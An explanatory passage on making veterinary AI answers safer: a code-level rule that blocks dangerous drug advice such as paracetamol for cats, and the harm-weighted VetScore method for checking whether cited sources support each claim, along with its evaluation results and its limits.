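For a few well-known dangers, a developer can add a fixed rule in ordinary program code that runs outside the model. The code looks for the drug and the species in the conversation and checks them against a table written by specialists. If the model's draft recommends paracetamol for a cat, the code blocks the draft and shows a warning instead, even if the model is confident and would give the same answer every time.

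The table can also hold dose limits. In the earlier example of the 3 kg newborn, a limit of 25 mg/kg a day would block the older child's dose. The code can also use the table to determine when to prompt the user for more information. For example, it would prompt a pet owner for the species only if the owner hasn't named it and the drug's entries differ between dogs and cats.

Such a rule covers only the exceptions listed in the table, and it has to recognise them in everyday language. An owner may write "Tylenol" or "Panadol" instead of "paracetamol", and "my Siamese" instead of "my cat". The rule can also block a good answer, such as when a vet asks how to treat a cat that has swallowed paracetamol, or when an owner mentions the cat while asking about their own headache. To avoid this, the code has to check whether the draft recommends giving the drug to the cat, which may require another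 language model that could also make mistakes. Developers should therefore test whether the rule blocks a dose for a cat while still allowing one for a dog.

### Checking claims by how much harm they could do

A fixed rule can't cover everything in a long answer, so a developer may also want to check each claim against a source. Most methods for doing this treat all claims as equally important. Kartáč and colleagues, whose work a company with a question-answering service for vets helped to fund, designed VetScore to give dangerous claims more weight. A language model splits a cited passage of an answer into separate claims. It then judges whether the quoted source supports each claim, and separately rates from 1 to 5 how much harm could follow if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. A definition might rate 1 and a drug dose 5. The score is

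score = 1 − [sum of w^p over unsupported claims] / [sum of w^p over all claims]

Here *w* is the harm rating and *p* is 2.426. The researchers chose this value so that claims rated 5 would carry half of the total weight if all five ratings were equally common.

Suppose an answer contains one dose, rated 5, that the source doesn't support, and three background facts, each rated 2, that it does. Three-quarters of the claims are supported, but the score is only about 0.25 because the dose has a weight of 49.6 and each background fact has a weight of 5.4.

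Kartáč and colleagues had six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 67 questions and quote their sources. Eighteen vets and veterinary students assessed 4,068 claims from the answers and judged that the quoted text did not support almost half of them. A citation is therefore weak evidence that a claim is right.

With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, VetScore's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.80 on whether a source supports a claim and 0.73 on harm. The experts agreed only moderately with one another about harm, which limits how precise any such rating can be. Weighting by harm made no significant difference to how well the 0-to-1 score matched the experts', but it was more useful for finding dangerous passages. The strongest judge models found at least 80% of the passages that the experts judged to contain an unsupported, high-risk claim. When the researchers ignored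 harm and flagged every passage with an unsupported claim, more than half of the flagged passages were false alarms.

VetScore could still miss a majority-answer error, because it tests only whether the quoted text supports the claim, not whether the text is about the right animal. Suppose an answer tells a cat's owner "the recommended dose is 10 mg/kg every eight hours" and quotes those words from an article about dogs. The claim matches the quotation, so it could pass. The quotations in the test averaged only 128 characters, so a quotation can easily leave out the species. A developer could add a separate check that the article covers the patient's species and age group.

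The method also assesses only the claims an answer contains. If an answer correctly quotes the dog's dose but leaves out the source's warning about cats, the omission doesn't lower its score.
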